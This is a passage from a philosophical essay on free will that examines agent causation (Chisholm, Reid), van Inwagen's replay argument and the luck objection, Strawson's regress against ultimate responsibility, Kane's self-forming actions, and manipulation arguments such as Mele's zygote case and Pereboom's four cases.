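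His entry also suggests a reply to al-Ashʿarī, who complained that the Mu'tazilites limited God's power by claiming that people produce their own acts. A God who could make only puppets would be less powerful than one who could also make independent beings. This is a good reply if independent creatures are possible. But being unable to make a four-sided triangle doesn't make God weak, and someone who accepts the argument from production thinks a created ultimate source is impossible in the same way. Appealing to God's power can't settle whether they are right.

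Schelling says that his general argument will not satisfy anyone who looks deeper, but that it does show being in God need not exclude self-determination. Frisch reads the whole essay as a conditional argument: if people conceive of their freedom in a certain way, reality must have a certain structure, but nobody has to accept the starting point. On this reading, Schelling describes a consistent possibility without proving that anyone has such freedom.

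Even that possibility is not fully secure. Schelling gives good reasons to reject the claim that a dependent thing must lack a character of its own, and Kierkegaard gives good reasons to reject the claim that a more powerful maker must leave its creatures less free. But the argument from production relies on neither of these claims, and it applies to Kierkegaard's God just as it did to Durandus's. Even if God withdrew, what he had given the nurse might still settle her decision, just as Vaucanson's flute player would go on playing the same tune after Vaucanson left the room.

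## Chisholm's hand, staff and stone: the agent as a cause

Vaucanson chose every note his flute player would play. A maker might instead give its creation a power and let the creation decide how to use it. In *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued that people must have such a power if they are responsible for what they do. His example, from Aristotle's *Physics*, is a man whose hand moves a staff that moves a stone.

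### Where the chain stops

Chisholm starts with a man who shoots another man. He thinks the gunman is responsible only if he had the power both to fire and not to fire. The gunman could not have held back if somebody else forced his finger onto the trigger or hypnotised him. Chisholm says the same is true if the gunman's own beliefs and desires caused the shot and he was not responsible for having them. He compares a weak-willed man overcome by desire to a badly built dam broken by a flood, because neither could have done anything else. Chrysippus would answer that the gunman's desires are part of him, while a person who forces his finger is not. Chisholm thinks it makes no difference whether the cause is inside or outside the man.

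But if nothing caused the shot, nobody was responsible for it either. Chisholm therefore needs an event whose cause isn't another event, and the only candidate he finds for that cause is the man. He borrows two medieval terms, using *transeunt causation* for cases where one event causes another, as the motion of the staff causes the motion of the stone, and *immanent causation* for agent causation, where an agent causes an event.

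In Aristotle's example, the man moves his hand. Chisholm places the man's causal role earlier, because physiologists can explain the hand's motion by the muscles and the muscles' motion by events in the brain. He holds that the man himself caused at least one of these events, presumably one in the brain, and that no other event caused it. Nothing causes the man to cause it, and so "each of us, when we act, is a prime mover unmoved". Chisholm admits that some people would grant this privilege only to God.

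One objection is that the man moves his hand but does nothing to his brain, which he may not even know he has. Chisholm replies that people make many things happen without doing them in the ordinary sense. A man who picks up a staff also stirs the air and takes the weight off some blades of grass, perhaps without knowing it. The brain event is like the stirring of the air, except that it helps cause the staff's movement rather than resulting from it.

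Chisholm also answers the compatibilists' reply to Kant, which is that the nurse would have stayed if she had chosen to. This can be true even of someone who was unable to choose otherwise. A man terrified of dogs would stroke one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it. So the compatibilist has to add that the nurse could have *chosen* to stay, which is the point in dispute. This defeats the simple version of the reply, though compatibilists can still look for a better account of the ability to choose.

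Chisholm's first movers may not be at work very often. He allows that desires necessitate what people do "perhaps more often than not".

### A power on loan

Much of this comes from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. In *On the Liberty of Moral Agents*, part of his *Essays on the Active Powers* (1788), he defines a moral agent's liberty as a power over the determinations of his own will, meaning his decisions. Reid argues that a decision is an effect, so something with the power to produce it must have caused it. The cause is either the person whose decision it is or some other being. If another being produced it, directly or through instruments, the deed belongs to that being.

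Reid answered an old objection, which he traced to Hobbes. If freedom is the power to act as one wills, then freedom to will must be the power to will as one wills. That leads to an endless series of earlier acts of will, which Anselm also had to avoid. Reid replied that the objection depends on a definition of freedom he didn't accept. In his account, the person causes the decision, and no earlier decision is needed.

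Reid then says that "this power is given by his Maker". God can increase it or take it away, and Reid pictures God as having a hook in the creature's nose and letting out as much line as he likes. Reid's God keeps a firmer hold on the creature than Kierkegaard's does, but he still does not choose what the creature does with the power he leaves it.

Reid therefore accepts step 1 of the argument from production, since even the power to decide comes from the maker. He also seems to accept step 3. An ancient author had said that Cato was good because he could not be otherwise, and Reid objects that this praises Cato's constitution, "which was no more the work of Cato, than his existence". But Reid denies step 2. The nurse received the power to leave or to stay, but how she would use it was not part of what she received. If her aunt had given her a car, the gift would explain how she was able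 to drive to the coast, but not why she went there rather than to the mountains.

This escape is simpler than Anselm's because it doesn't require two wills of different kinds. Reid does require some judgement, since a being that could see no reason to prefer one option would have no use for the power. He denies that infants have it, and he thinks animals always follow their strongest impulse. On his view, then, the nurse gained a working power of choice only as she grew up.

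But Reid says both that a power produces nothing until its owner exerts it and that every change has a cause. An exertion seems to be a change, so it would need a cause too. If the nurse caused her exertion by exerting herself again, Reid's own definition leads to the same regress he blamed on Hobbes's. Chisholm avoids this by saying that the agent caused the brain event and that "there was nothing that he did to cause it", but that leaves very little to say about what it is for an agent to cause the event.

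### The date of the decision

In a 1934 lecture, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad asked how a cause that is not an event could explain when its effect happens. A spark that flew at noon explains why the barn caught fire at noon. But if the cause of the nurse's decision is the nurse, and not some event in her, then the cause had existed for thirty years, and nothing about it seems to explain why she decided on a Monday in March.

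Part of the answer is that her circumstances included events that happened at particular times, even if she herself is not an event. The nursing school had a deadline, and it took her most of a year to find out whether she could afford the fees. These facts explain why she decided at about that time, but not why she decided on Monday when she could as easily have decided on Tuesday.

Randolph Clarke's version of agent causation goes further and makes such facts part of the cause. In his view, the agent causes a free act, and events such as her having certain reasons also cause it, without determining it. In *Do the Results of Divine Actions Have Preceding Causes?*, von Wachter (2011) asks whether the act then has two causes where one would be enough, much as Durandus asked about God and the fire. Clarke could reply that the agent settles what her reasons leave open. Her reasons would then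 place her decision within a certain period, but she alone would choose Monday.

A better reply is that Broad asks too much of a cause. An atom of radium can sit unchanged for a thousand years and then decay. Physicists can't say why it decayed when it did, but they don't conclude that the atom had nothing to do with it. So the nurse could still be the cause even if we can't explain the exact moment. But most people would call the atom's decay a matter of chance, which is a problem for the comparison.

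### What "she caused it" adds

Chisholm thought another objection more difficult. On his account, no change in the agent causes the brain event. The event would look the same whether she caused it or it simply happened, so one may wonder what it adds to say that she caused it.

Chisholm answers that the difference is just that she caused it in one case and not in the other. To anyone who finds this empty, he points out that causation by events raises the same question. If a flood comes and then a dam breaks, it is no easier to say what we add by claiming that the flood *caused* the break. Following Reid, he suggests that people get the idea of a cause from experiencing their own power, so causation by agents may be the clearer notion.

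The comparison is fair as far as meaning goes, since there is no agreed account of what any kind of causing is. But people can test whether floods break dams by looking at a similar dam that had no flood, or at a stronger dam that had the same one. Nobody can remove the nurse but leave her brain and her reasons as they were, to see whether the decision still happens. Her own experience is also weak evidence. Reid himself quotes Joseph Priestley, who granted that people naturally trace their actions to themselves but thought they were wrong to stop there.

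In a 1995 essay, Chisholm called his distinction between agent causation and event causation a mistake. He said that what he had named agent causation is a kind of event causation.

### Alice a thousand times over

Peter van Inwagen, an American philosopher, believes that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. He nevertheless thinks free will is a mystery, because the absence of determinism seems to rule it out too. His best-known argument for this, in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), is about Alice, who is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth. Nothing determines which she will do. After she acts, God returns the universe to its state just before and lets it run again, a thousand times over.

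Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes the figures that van Inwagen imagines. Counting the original occasion, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after a hundred replays. After a thousand, she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times, so she has been truthful a little over 49 per cent of the time. A fair coin tossed 1,001 times would land within sixteen heads of an even split about two times in three, and Alice is within eight. A spectator who had watched all these replays could only say that the chances of her telling the truth in the next one were about even. Van Inwagen concludes that what she does next is a matter of chance. Since the next replay starts exactly as the original did, what she did originally was a matter of chance too.

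Adding that Alice is an agent-cause doesn't obviously help. Suppose she caused herself to tell the truth on 493 occasions and to lie on 508. Which she will cause next still looks like a coin toss.

Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, attacks the argument at an earlier step than most critics do. Van Inwagen expects the proportion of lies to settle down because of the law of large numbers. That law applies only to trials that all have the same fixed probability, and the argument was supposed to establish that Alice's lying has a probability at all. In Buchak's alternative run of results, Alice lies in the first replay, tells the truth in the next 9, lies in the next 90 and tells the truth in the next 900. Her lies then make up 10 per cent of the total after ten replays, 91 per cent after a hundred and about 9 per cent after a thousand, and if the pattern continues, the proportion never settles.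 Nothing in the set-up makes this run less likely than van Inwagen's figures. A libertarian can therefore hold that a free act has no objective probability until the agent acts.

Buchak is right that van Inwagen assumed his figures, but it's less clear that Alice would have more control without them. A liar whose record swings between 9 and 91 per cent doesn't seem to have more control than one whose record stays near 50. Pruss (2022) lists three possible results of the replays: the proportion settles somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, Alice makes the same choice every time, or the proportion never settles. The same choice every time would suggest that something about Alice had fixed it. So none of the three results would reveal an agent settling an open question, and counting outcomes is probably the wrong way to look for one. If a thousand different people had faced Alice's choice and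 split evenly, nobody would infer that none of them had decided anything.

But those thousand people would have had different characters, while Alice is the same in every replay. She is just as honest and just as afraid of being found out, and she has thought just as hard about whether to lie. Nothing about her explains why she told the truth in one replay and lied in the next. If she did well the first time, she seems to have been lucky. This is the *luck objection*, and it raises the same question as Anselm's angels, with one agent instead of two.

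Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, presses this objection without relying on percentages. He argues that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish the actions they count as free from outcomes that everyone would agree are random. Suppose a surgeon has put a randomising device in Alice's brain, and the device picks which of her own motives will win. From outside, and perhaps to Alice, each replay could look just as it did without the device. A defender of agent causation will say that the device settles the matter in one case and Alice settles it in the other. That is a real difference if an agent can settle something. But Chisholm gave the same answer to the previous objection, so it won't satisfy anyone who found it empty there.

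Von Wachter thinks the puzzle comes from assuming that every event results from either a determining process or a chancy one. He proposes a third kind of event, the *choice event*, which the agent brings about directly and no earlier event causes. The agent considers a reason and responds to it, rather than being pushed by it. This describes deliberation better than the comparison with a coin does, because a coin doesn't consider reasons. But Alice considered the same reasons every time, and she responded sometimes one way and sometimes the other.

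Chisholm tried to make sense of Leibniz's claim that motives "incline without necessitating". He imagines an official who would never ask for a bribe, but who could not resist if he learned that somebody was leaving $10,000 for him behind the garage. Chisholm says the official's greed inclines him because he can resist doing anything to get the money but can't resist letting it come. This account fits the official but not the nurse, who actively sought a place at nursing school. It also implies that the official could not help accepting the money, so his greed is not an example of a motive that leaves a person a choice about what she then does.

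The agent-causal theorist can say that Alice's truthfulness is her doing because she caused it, and that she did so out of honesty she really had, which distinguishes her act from the result of a coin toss. But the theorist can't point to a fact about Alice beforehand that explains why she acted on honesty this time rather than on a competing motive. A compatibilist can, but must admit that the explanation leads back to her parents.

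### How a thing made of parts could have such a power

Reid could say that God gave people the power of choice. Someone who thinks the nurse is made of cells and that nobody designed her has to explain how cells could together form an unmoved mover.

A libertarian might do without the unmoved mover and say that events in the nurse's mind caused her decision without determining it. In *Agent-Causation and supervenience*, Rigato discusses the philosopher Derk Pereboom's objection that if those events left the decision open, and only events are causes, then nothing settled it and the agent has disappeared. Rigato adds that the agent also disappears if she is only a collection of parts, because then her neurons cause whatever we say she causes. To settle anything herself, she must have a power beyond the combined powers of her parts.

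Rigato (2016), in *The Agent as Her Self*, supports the idea that the agent is a cause with cases of people who have Tourette syndrome. One woman held back her tics at home and let them out on long walks in the woods. Rigato thinks that the woman's urges can't explain why she acted differently in the two places, and that the woman herself must have intervened. But the woman also wanted her family not to see the tics, and a compatibilist can say that at home this wish was stronger than her urges.

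Philosophers usually call the kind of power Rigato needs *emergent*. An emergent thing depends on its parts for its existence, but it can do things that the powers and arrangement of the parts do not explain. Wetness isn't emergent in this sense, since chemists can explain it by how water molecules behave. Timothy O'Connor, in *Persons and Causes* (2000), based agent causation on emergence, holding that a sufficiently complex organism gains the power to directly cause any of several intentions. Juan Morales also combines emergence with agent causation in *Emergent agent causation* (2023).

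Rigato says that for an agent to be a cause, the neurons must not be deterministic, because if they were, each state of the brain would fix the next and leave nothing for the agent to cause. There must also be exceptions to the *causal closure* of the physical world, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. She thinks every mental change could still come with a change in the brain. Following Robert Bishop and E. J. Lowe, she says that closure is a philosophical assumption that no experiment has proved.

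That is correct, but no experiment has found a brain event for which the physical causes were insufficient and a person supplied the rest. Rigato argues that science allows for such an event, but somebody who didn't already want agents to be causes would have little reason to believe that one occurs.

If emergent powers exist, they help with one part of the argument from production. The river comparison made it seem that a thing can only pass on what it got from upstream. An emergent power would be new when it appeared, so the nurse could do something that neither her parents' genes nor the cells they built could do without her. But a new power need not be a power to do either of two things. It might respond to each situation in exactly one way, as heat does, and then her decision would still follow from her nature and circumstances. Rigato holds that compatibilists have as much reason as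 libertarians to believe in agent-causes, so she doesn't think such a power has to leave the future open. Reid's power does have to leave it open, and in his account God ensures that it does.

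## Choosing one's own character: Strawson's regress and Kane's answer

Reid said that Cato's constitution was no more Cato's work than his existence was. Most people would reply that an adult's character is at least partly her own work. Suppose the nurse notices, a year into her new job, that she keeps quiet when doctors make mistakes. She decides to become braver, rehearses what she will say, and makes herself speak up about small things. By the following spring, she stops a consultant from prescribing ten times the right dose. Her parents never taught her to do that, and she seems to deserve the credit.

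In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Galen Strawson (1994) argues that nobody could ever be ultimately responsible for what they do.

### Strawson's regress

Strawson gives several versions of the argument. The simplest goes roughly as follows:

1. People do what they do because of the way they are.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what they do, they must be ultimately responsible for the way they are, at least in the mental respects that matter.
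3. To be ultimately responsible for the way they are, they must have deliberately made themselves that way.
4. But they could do this only from a nature they already had, and they would have to be ultimately responsible for that nature too.
5. This goes back without end, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

The nurse meets Strawson's third premise, which requires a person to have consciously chosen her character and succeeded in bringing it about, not just to have caused it by accident. The fourth premise is the problem. She chose courage because she already cared more about patients than about being liked, and she kept at it because she was already persistent. To be ultimately responsible for her courage, she would have to have chosen to be caring and persistent, and she would have needed still earlier values to make that choice. Strawson doesn't deny that people can change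 themselves, but he says that both the wish to change and the success of the attempt depend on how heredity and experience have already shaped them.

The argument does not depend on determinism. If a random event in the nurse's brain made her persistent when she was twelve, she is no more responsible for her persistence than if she had inherited it.

Strawson's argument also doesn't require a maker, unlike the argument from production. A being that had always existed without choosing its nature would still fail his test. In 1994 he was willing to treat God as an unintelligible exception, but Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, quotes a later passage in which Strawson says that not even God could determine his own motives in the required way.

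The reply that worked best for Chrysippus and Leibniz, that a person's nature isn't something outside her, also fails against Strawson's argument. Strawson can agree and point out that her height isn't outside her either, yet she is not responsible for it. But this means his argument depends very heavily on the second premise, that she must be responsible for her character before she can be responsible for her acts.

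Friedrich Nietzsche mocked the same ambition in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), in a passage that Strawson quotes. Nietzsche calls the cause of itself "the best self-contradiction that has been conceived so far". In his view, people who want to bear the whole responsibility for their actions, and to absolve God, their ancestors, chance and society, are trying to cause themselves. He compares them to Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

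The mockery is fair to anyone who wants *entire* responsibility, but many people would settle for some. Weissman, in *Free Will*, keeps the phrase *causa sui* for an ordinary ability to change ourselves and other things. Conditions we didn't control made us much of what we are, but we gain this ability later, as people who have learned to read can choose their books. This involves no contradiction, and the nurse did it when she made herself braver. It doesn't answer Strawson, though, because which books a person chooses depends on what she is already like.

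### Kane's self-forming choices

The American philosopher Robert Kane accepts a demand much like Strawson's and thinks people can meet it. In his chapter of *Four Views on Free Will*, by Fischer, Kane and colleagues, he says that a person is ultimately responsible for an act only if they are responsible for anything that is a sufficient cause or motive of it. His example is Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand, I can do no other" when he broke with Rome. Kane allows that this may have been literally true. Luther could still be responsible, but only if his earlier struggles, in which he could have done otherwise, had helped make him a man who could do nothing else.

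This could restart Strawson's regress. Kane stops it with choices he calls *self-forming actions*, which have no sufficient cause and help form the character that later acts come from. Rogers's account of self-creation has the same structure. Most of what the nurse does can follow from her character, provided that she has made a few such choices.

Kane sees that a lack of sufficient causes is not enough for free will. He imagines a world in which God fixes everyone's motives and purposes but leaves their success to chance. An assassin there aims at a prime minister, but an undetermined twitch in his arm makes him hit an aide instead. The assassin could have done otherwise, since he might have hit the prime minister, but he could not have *wanted* otherwise. Kane thinks nobody in that world has free will. So he adds that the agent's will must not be set before a self-forming choice. She must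 be able to go either way on purpose and for good reasons, and she settles what she wants most only by choosing.

Kane thinks this happens when people are torn. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She feels she ought to stop and call for help, but she is ambitious and doesn't want to miss the meeting. Kane suggests that such a conflict creates a kind of chaos in the brain, which makes it sensitive to tiny undetermined events in the neurons. So nothing settles in advance whether she will stop.

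Whichever option the businesswoman chooses, she does not go against her judgement, because she has not yet come to prefer either. Her case differs from the one Kane uses to illustrate the objection that undetermined choices are flukes. In his example, a man called John deliberates between holidays in Hawaii and Colorado and comes to prefer Hawaii. If his choice is undetermined, exactly the same deliberation could have ended with his choosing Colorado, and he might then suspect that something was wrong with his brain.

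Kane also argues that a person can be responsible for an outcome that depended partly on chance. In his example, an angry husband swings his arm at his wife's glass table, and undetermined events in his nerves leave open whether he will hit it hard enough to break it. If the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by blaming chance, because he was trying to break it and succeeded despite the chance that he would fail.

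This is why Kane gives the businesswoman two efforts at once. Her effort to stop occurs in one network of neurons in her brain, and her effort to go on to her meeting occurs in another. The networks interfere with each other, so the uncertainty that hinders each effort comes from her own desire to do the opposite. Whether she stops or goes on, she succeeds, against resistance, in something she was trying to do, as the husband did. Since she was trying to do it for her own reasons, Kane thinks she is responsible for it.

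### Why critics still see chance

The husband is to blame because he tried to break the table. He would have been nearly as much to blame if it had survived, and chance affected only how much damage he did. The businesswoman was trying both to help and to get to her meeting, whichever effort succeeded. If her responsibility comes from her efforts, as his does, she is responsible for making both, but not obviously for stopping *rather than* going on, which is what anyone would praise her for.

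Suppose a woman can't decide which of two friends to have dinner with, so she phones both at once and goes out with whichever answers first. Either way, she gets something she was trying to get and had a reason to want, but she didn't choose between her friends. Kane would say that her case differs from the businesswoman's because the friends settle the matter, whereas everything that settles the businesswoman's choice happens inside her. That is true, but a randomising device in the businesswoman's brain would also be inside her.

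Strawson, replying to an earlier version of Kane's theory, asked why a person whose undetermined efforts improve her character is not "merely lucky". The second effort does not remove this difficulty, which is the luck objection that Alice's replays raised against Chisholm. Alfred Mele, quoted in Information Philosopher's *Alfred Mele's Modest Libertarianism*, pictures an agent's decision as the landing of a ball on a tiny roulette wheel in her head. When she has judged one option best, that option gets most of the wheel. The businesswoman is torn, so her wheel would be more evenly divided, and the choices that Kane needs most would be the ones that depend most on where the ball lands.

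Kane can say that the wheel is a poor analogy, because the ball is separate from the agent's reasons and the businesswoman's efforts are not. He is right that her reasons are at work until the end. But he can't add, as Reid would, that she herself decides between them by some further power, because he thinks agent causation only creates more mysteries. His account therefore contains only the two efforts and the fact that one of them succeeded.

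The businesswoman's two efforts come from her conscience and her ambition, which she got from her upbringing or from earlier choices between motives that it gave her. Kane's demand allows this, because he requires responsibility only for *sufficient* causes and motives, and when she is torn her character isn't sufficient for either choice. Hartman therefore doubts Strawson's claim that Kane accepts the second premise. Kane accepts it for Luther at the end of his struggles, but not for someone still struggling. Like other libertarians, Kane denies step 2 of the argument from production, so he has to say what her settling the matter consists in. His account of the two efforts is the most detailed answer a libertarian has given without a special kind of cause, but it doesn't show how it is up to her whether she stops or goes on.

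Nobody knows whether brains work in the way Kane needs. On Information Philosopher's page, Mele also quotes a warning that neurons may be so hot, wet and massive that quantum effects in them quickly cancel out. Strawson adds that determinism can't be disproved, so on Kane's view we could never know that anyone was responsible. That would be a practical problem for courts, but it is no reason to think Kane is wrong.

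### Whether responsibility must go all the way back

Other philosophers say Kane should not have accepted so much of the demand. If a friend visited you in hospital because he was fond of you, you would thank him without asking whether he had chosen to be fond of people. So it isn't obvious that the nurse must be responsible for being someone who cares about patients before she can deserve credit for protecting one.

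Randolph Clarke, whose version of agent causation gives reasons a part in causing a free act, rejects the demand. Hartman lists him among those who think that an agent with the power to cause her own decisions would have enough control over them, even if she was not responsible for the features of her mind that explain them. Hartman also reports that in a 2005 paper Clarke treated the demand as stricter than anything common sense requires, and complained that Strawson gives no real argument for it. Strawson does say that the demand is half-hidden in ordinary thought, and that his argument convinces almost all his students, with only two rejecting it in fifteen years. But the reactions of students who have just heard a clever argument are not the best evidence of what people believed before hearing it.

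Hartman thinks common sense includes conflicting beliefs about whether people can deserve credit for luck. For example, two citizens would both help a beggar if they had been well brought up, but only one of them was, and only he stops to help. Most people would praise him more than the other, although neither man chose his upbringing. Yet many of them also believe that nobody should get credit for what he couldn't control. If both beliefs are common, Strawson can't rely on only one of them without saying why.

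John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, objects to the idea that responsibility needs *total control*, which means control over every factor the act depended on. The nurse could not have stopped the consultant if a meteorite had destroyed the earth that morning, and she had no control over whether one did, but nobody thinks this matters to her responsibility. As Hartman concedes, though, Strawson doesn't require total control. Strawson asks only about the parts of her mind that explain what she did, and it is much more plausible that she ought to answer for her concern for patients than for the absence of a meteorite.

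Fischer's own theory replies more directly. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, requires only *guidance control*, which a person has when her act comes from a process of decision that is her own and responds suitably to reasons. The nurse would have kept quiet if the dose had been right, and that is part of what makes her responsible for speaking up when it was wrong. The process becomes her own during her moral education, when she comes to believe as a child that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them. Her history therefore matters to Fischer, but only as far back as the time when she learned to see herself this way, and she need not have chosen to learn it.

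Strawson would question the second of those beliefs. A child can grow up believing that bad harvests are her fault, even though she is not to blame for them. Fischer can reply that the child has no control over harvests, whereas the nurse does guide what she says to the consultant. That answers the example, but it leaves open whether guiding one's acts is enough to deserve praise or blame when one had no part in becoming the person who guides them. Fischer thinks it is enough, and Strawson disagrees.

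### A child's first choices

The small-steps reply, which Hartman sketches by drawing on Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006), tries to make the beginning of responsibility less mysterious. At some age a child becomes able to understand moral reasons and act on them, and she is only very slightly responsible for her first acts after that. When the nurse was nine and gave up an afternoon to sit with her grandmother, she deserved a little credit. Many such afternoons made her slightly responsible for the sort of girl she was becoming, which made her more responsible for what she did next, until she was as responsible as any other adult.

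Strawson assumes that a person can be responsible for an act only if responsibility passes to it from something earlier. On the small-steps view, responsibility can arise from conditions for which nobody was responsible. Other abilities begin this way. A child, for example, learns her first language without another language to learn it in, and there is no first day on which she can speak.

The picture works whether or not determinism is true, which fits Mele's stated agnosticism about compatibilism. It may also make the luck objection less worrying for libertarians. If chance played some part in what a nine-year-old did, that matters little, because people would not blame her much anyway.

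But small steps alone don't answer the regress. If the girl had no responsibility for her first act, adding more acts of the same kind would never produce any. If she had a little, then she had it without being responsible for the character from which she acted, and Strawson's second premise is false in her case. So anyone who gives the small-steps reply has to reject that premise, just as Fischer does. Their advantage is that they reject it in the case where this is easiest to believe, since giving a child a little credit for kindness commits them to much less than saying that an adult could deserve hell.

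Hartman also suggests that cases like Susan Wolf's JoJo make Strawson's premise attractive. JoJo is a cruel dictator's favourite son, who grows up at his father's side and later sends people to the torture chamber on a whim. Hardly anyone thinks he is fully to blame, which tempts people to conclude that nobody is to blame for acting from a character they didn't choose. Hartman replies that JoJo's upbringing damaged his ability to see what is wrong with torture, while the nurse's gave her the ability to see why a patient's safety matters. She was lucky to get that ability, but responsibility requires it. This explains why we treat JoJo as a special case, but Strawson can agree that the nurse has an ability JoJo lacks and still deny that using it makes her *ultimately* responsible.

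### Autonomy and ultimate desert

How much the nurse loses if Strawson is right depends on what he means by ultimate responsibility. He explains it as the kind that would make it at least intelligible that God could justly send some people to hell forever and reward others in heaven. According to Hartman, several philosophers, including Clarke and Fischer, think this image causes confusion. Strawson has also described ultimate responsibility less dramatically, in terms of desert that doesn't depend on any good that punishment or reward might do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* calls this *basic desert*, and on its account all sceptics about moral responsibility deny that holding anyone responsible in this sense is justified.

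A person can lack basic desert and still govern herself. The nurse looked at her own timidity, judged it by values she held, and got rid of much of it. Strawson accepts that people do such things. He says a trait can seem foreign to someone, but only against a background of other traits that she identifies with. Many theories of autonomy require something close to this, and the regress gives no reason to think that it never happens.

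The regress threatens autonomy if self-government means choosing every principle one lives by. Strawson calls this "true self-determination", and he seems right that nobody could have it. But it would be a strange thing to want. A person's first choice of values would be as unmotivated as the choice Schelling attributed to Judas, and it would hardly be an achievement.

Desert is harder to give up. Strawson says that punishing people for what they do is ultimately no more just than punishing them for the colour of their hair. He admits in an interview, *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, that he can't really live with this conclusion from day to day. If he is right, then in the sense of basic desert, the nurse did not deserve praise for stopping the consultant, and a colleague who saw the mistake and kept quiet did not deserve blame. But the regress applies equally to the woman blackmailed into nursing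 school, so it doesn't remove the difference between her and the nurse.

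## Ernie: an agent designed to perform one act

Strawson's regress applies to everyone, whether or not anybody made them. Yet many people feel that a man's action is less his own if his maker planned it. Leibniz's God is close to such a maker, but he wanted the best possible world and only accepted the sins in it. The American philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a goddess who wants one particular event and makes a man to bring it about.

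### Diana's zygote

Mele tells the story in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). In a deterministic universe, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the laws of nature and the whole state of the universe, so she can work out that a zygote (a fertilised egg) with a particular make-up, inside a woman called Mary, would grow into a man who would bring about the event thirty years later. He would decide after rational deliberation that a certain act was best, do it for that reason, and so cause the event. Diana therefore assembles that zygote from atoms in Mary.

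Thirty years later the man, Ernie, is mentally healthy and ideally self-controlled, he reasons well from sound enough beliefs, and nobody has forced any relevant attitude on him. If he has values he can't give up, they don't motivate this act. Mele chose these details so that Ernie would meet conditions that Mele had proposed as enough for free action if compatibilism is true. Mele didn't specify the act at first, but later suggested that Ernie might poison his aunt to inherit her money and get out of financial trouble.

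The *zygote argument* has three lines:

1. Ernie is not free or morally responsible for anything, because of how his zygote came about in his deterministic universe.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, the origin of Ernie's zygote does not differ significantly from that of any normal human zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism precludes free action and moral responsibility.

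Fischer notes in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011) that Mele doesn't accept the conclusion himself, because he is undecided about the first premise. The second premise is easier to defend. If the nurse lives in a deterministic universe, the state of the world before her conception determined her resignation, just as the state Diana inspected determined the poisoning. Ernie's case differs only in that somebody knew what would happen and wanted it.

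The argument from production depends on step 3, a general principle about where the source of an act lies. Mele's argument requires less, since a reader with no view about ultimate sources may still feel that Ernie is not to blame for the poisoning.

### Why brain surgery is easier to explain

Philosophers had told stories about manipulated people before Ernie, but most were about adults. In their survey *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) compare Ernie with two of Mele's other characters. Chuck enjoys killing people, and years ago he deliberately hardened himself until he had no qualms about cruelty. Sweet Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until a team of psychologists erases her values while she sleeps and gives her Chuck's. She wakes up with a desire to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, but she finds that it fits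 all her values, and she kills him that afternoon.

Most people would blame Chuck and excuse Sally, and compatibilists can explain why. On what De Marco's *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* calls a bypassing view, Sally is not responsible because she acquired her new values in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, so she never had a chance to examine and reject them.

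This explanation does not work for Ernie. Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass, and he got his values as other children do. Fischer's requirement that a person come to see himself as responsible during his moral education doesn't excuse Ernie either, because his was ordinary. De Marco and Cyr describe the general worry that whenever compatibilists name a condition that some victim fails to meet, their opponents can probably invent another victim who meets it.

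We might excuse Sally because the psychologists destroyed her kind character and used her body to commit a murder she would have found unthinkable. But that reason doesn't apply to Ernie, because he had no earlier character for Diana to destroy.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom, who raised the disappearing agent objection, argues through four cases that move in small steps from manipulation to ordinary life. In each, Professor Plum decides to kill a woman called White for selfish reasons and meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility.

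In the first case, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about his situation. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic and ensures that he decides to kill her, which he would not have done otherwise. In the second, his makers programmed him at the start of his life, much as Diana did with Ernie. In the third, he has the same tendencies because he grew up in an egoistic society. In the fourth, he has them through ordinary causes in a deterministic world, and nobody has manipulated him.

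Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly not responsible in the first case and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects Plum's responsibility. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. He thinks the best explanation for this is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in every case.

Michael McKenna considers the cases in reverse order. An open-minded person who starts with the fourth case has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible, and should be undecided about it. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any way that matters, she should be undecided about the first case too.

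Both men rely on the same claims of no difference, so those claims can't settle which of them is right. But a confident judgement about one case should count for more than indecision about another. If two keys are identical and I have found that one doesn't open the door, I should conclude that the other won't either, even though I haven't tried it. So McKenna also has to make people less confident about the first case. He argues that our intuitions developed along with our ordinary practices and become unreliable in situations as strange as Plum's. He also points to real people, such as some new parents and religious converts, whose values changed radically in ways they didn't foresee or control. We don't usually excuse what converts do afterwards. The comparison is fair for Sally, but a convert usually has some time to get used to his new values, while Plum starts reasoning as soon as the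 neuroscientists have pressed the button.

A compatibilist could also hold Plum responsible in the last three cases but excuse him in the first, because there the neuroscientists interfered with an adult who would otherwise have reasoned differently. Pereboom would then have to start his argument from the second case, which is Ernie's.

### Holding Ernie responsible

Philosophers call the claim that the manipulated person is responsible a *hard-line* reply. Harry Frankfurt gives this reply in nearly every such case, because he thinks the origin of a person's motives makes no difference to how freely that person acts. Fischer gives a hard-line reply about Ernie, but Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, describes Fischer's main strategy as a soft-line reply, on which manipulated people are responsible in some cases but not others.

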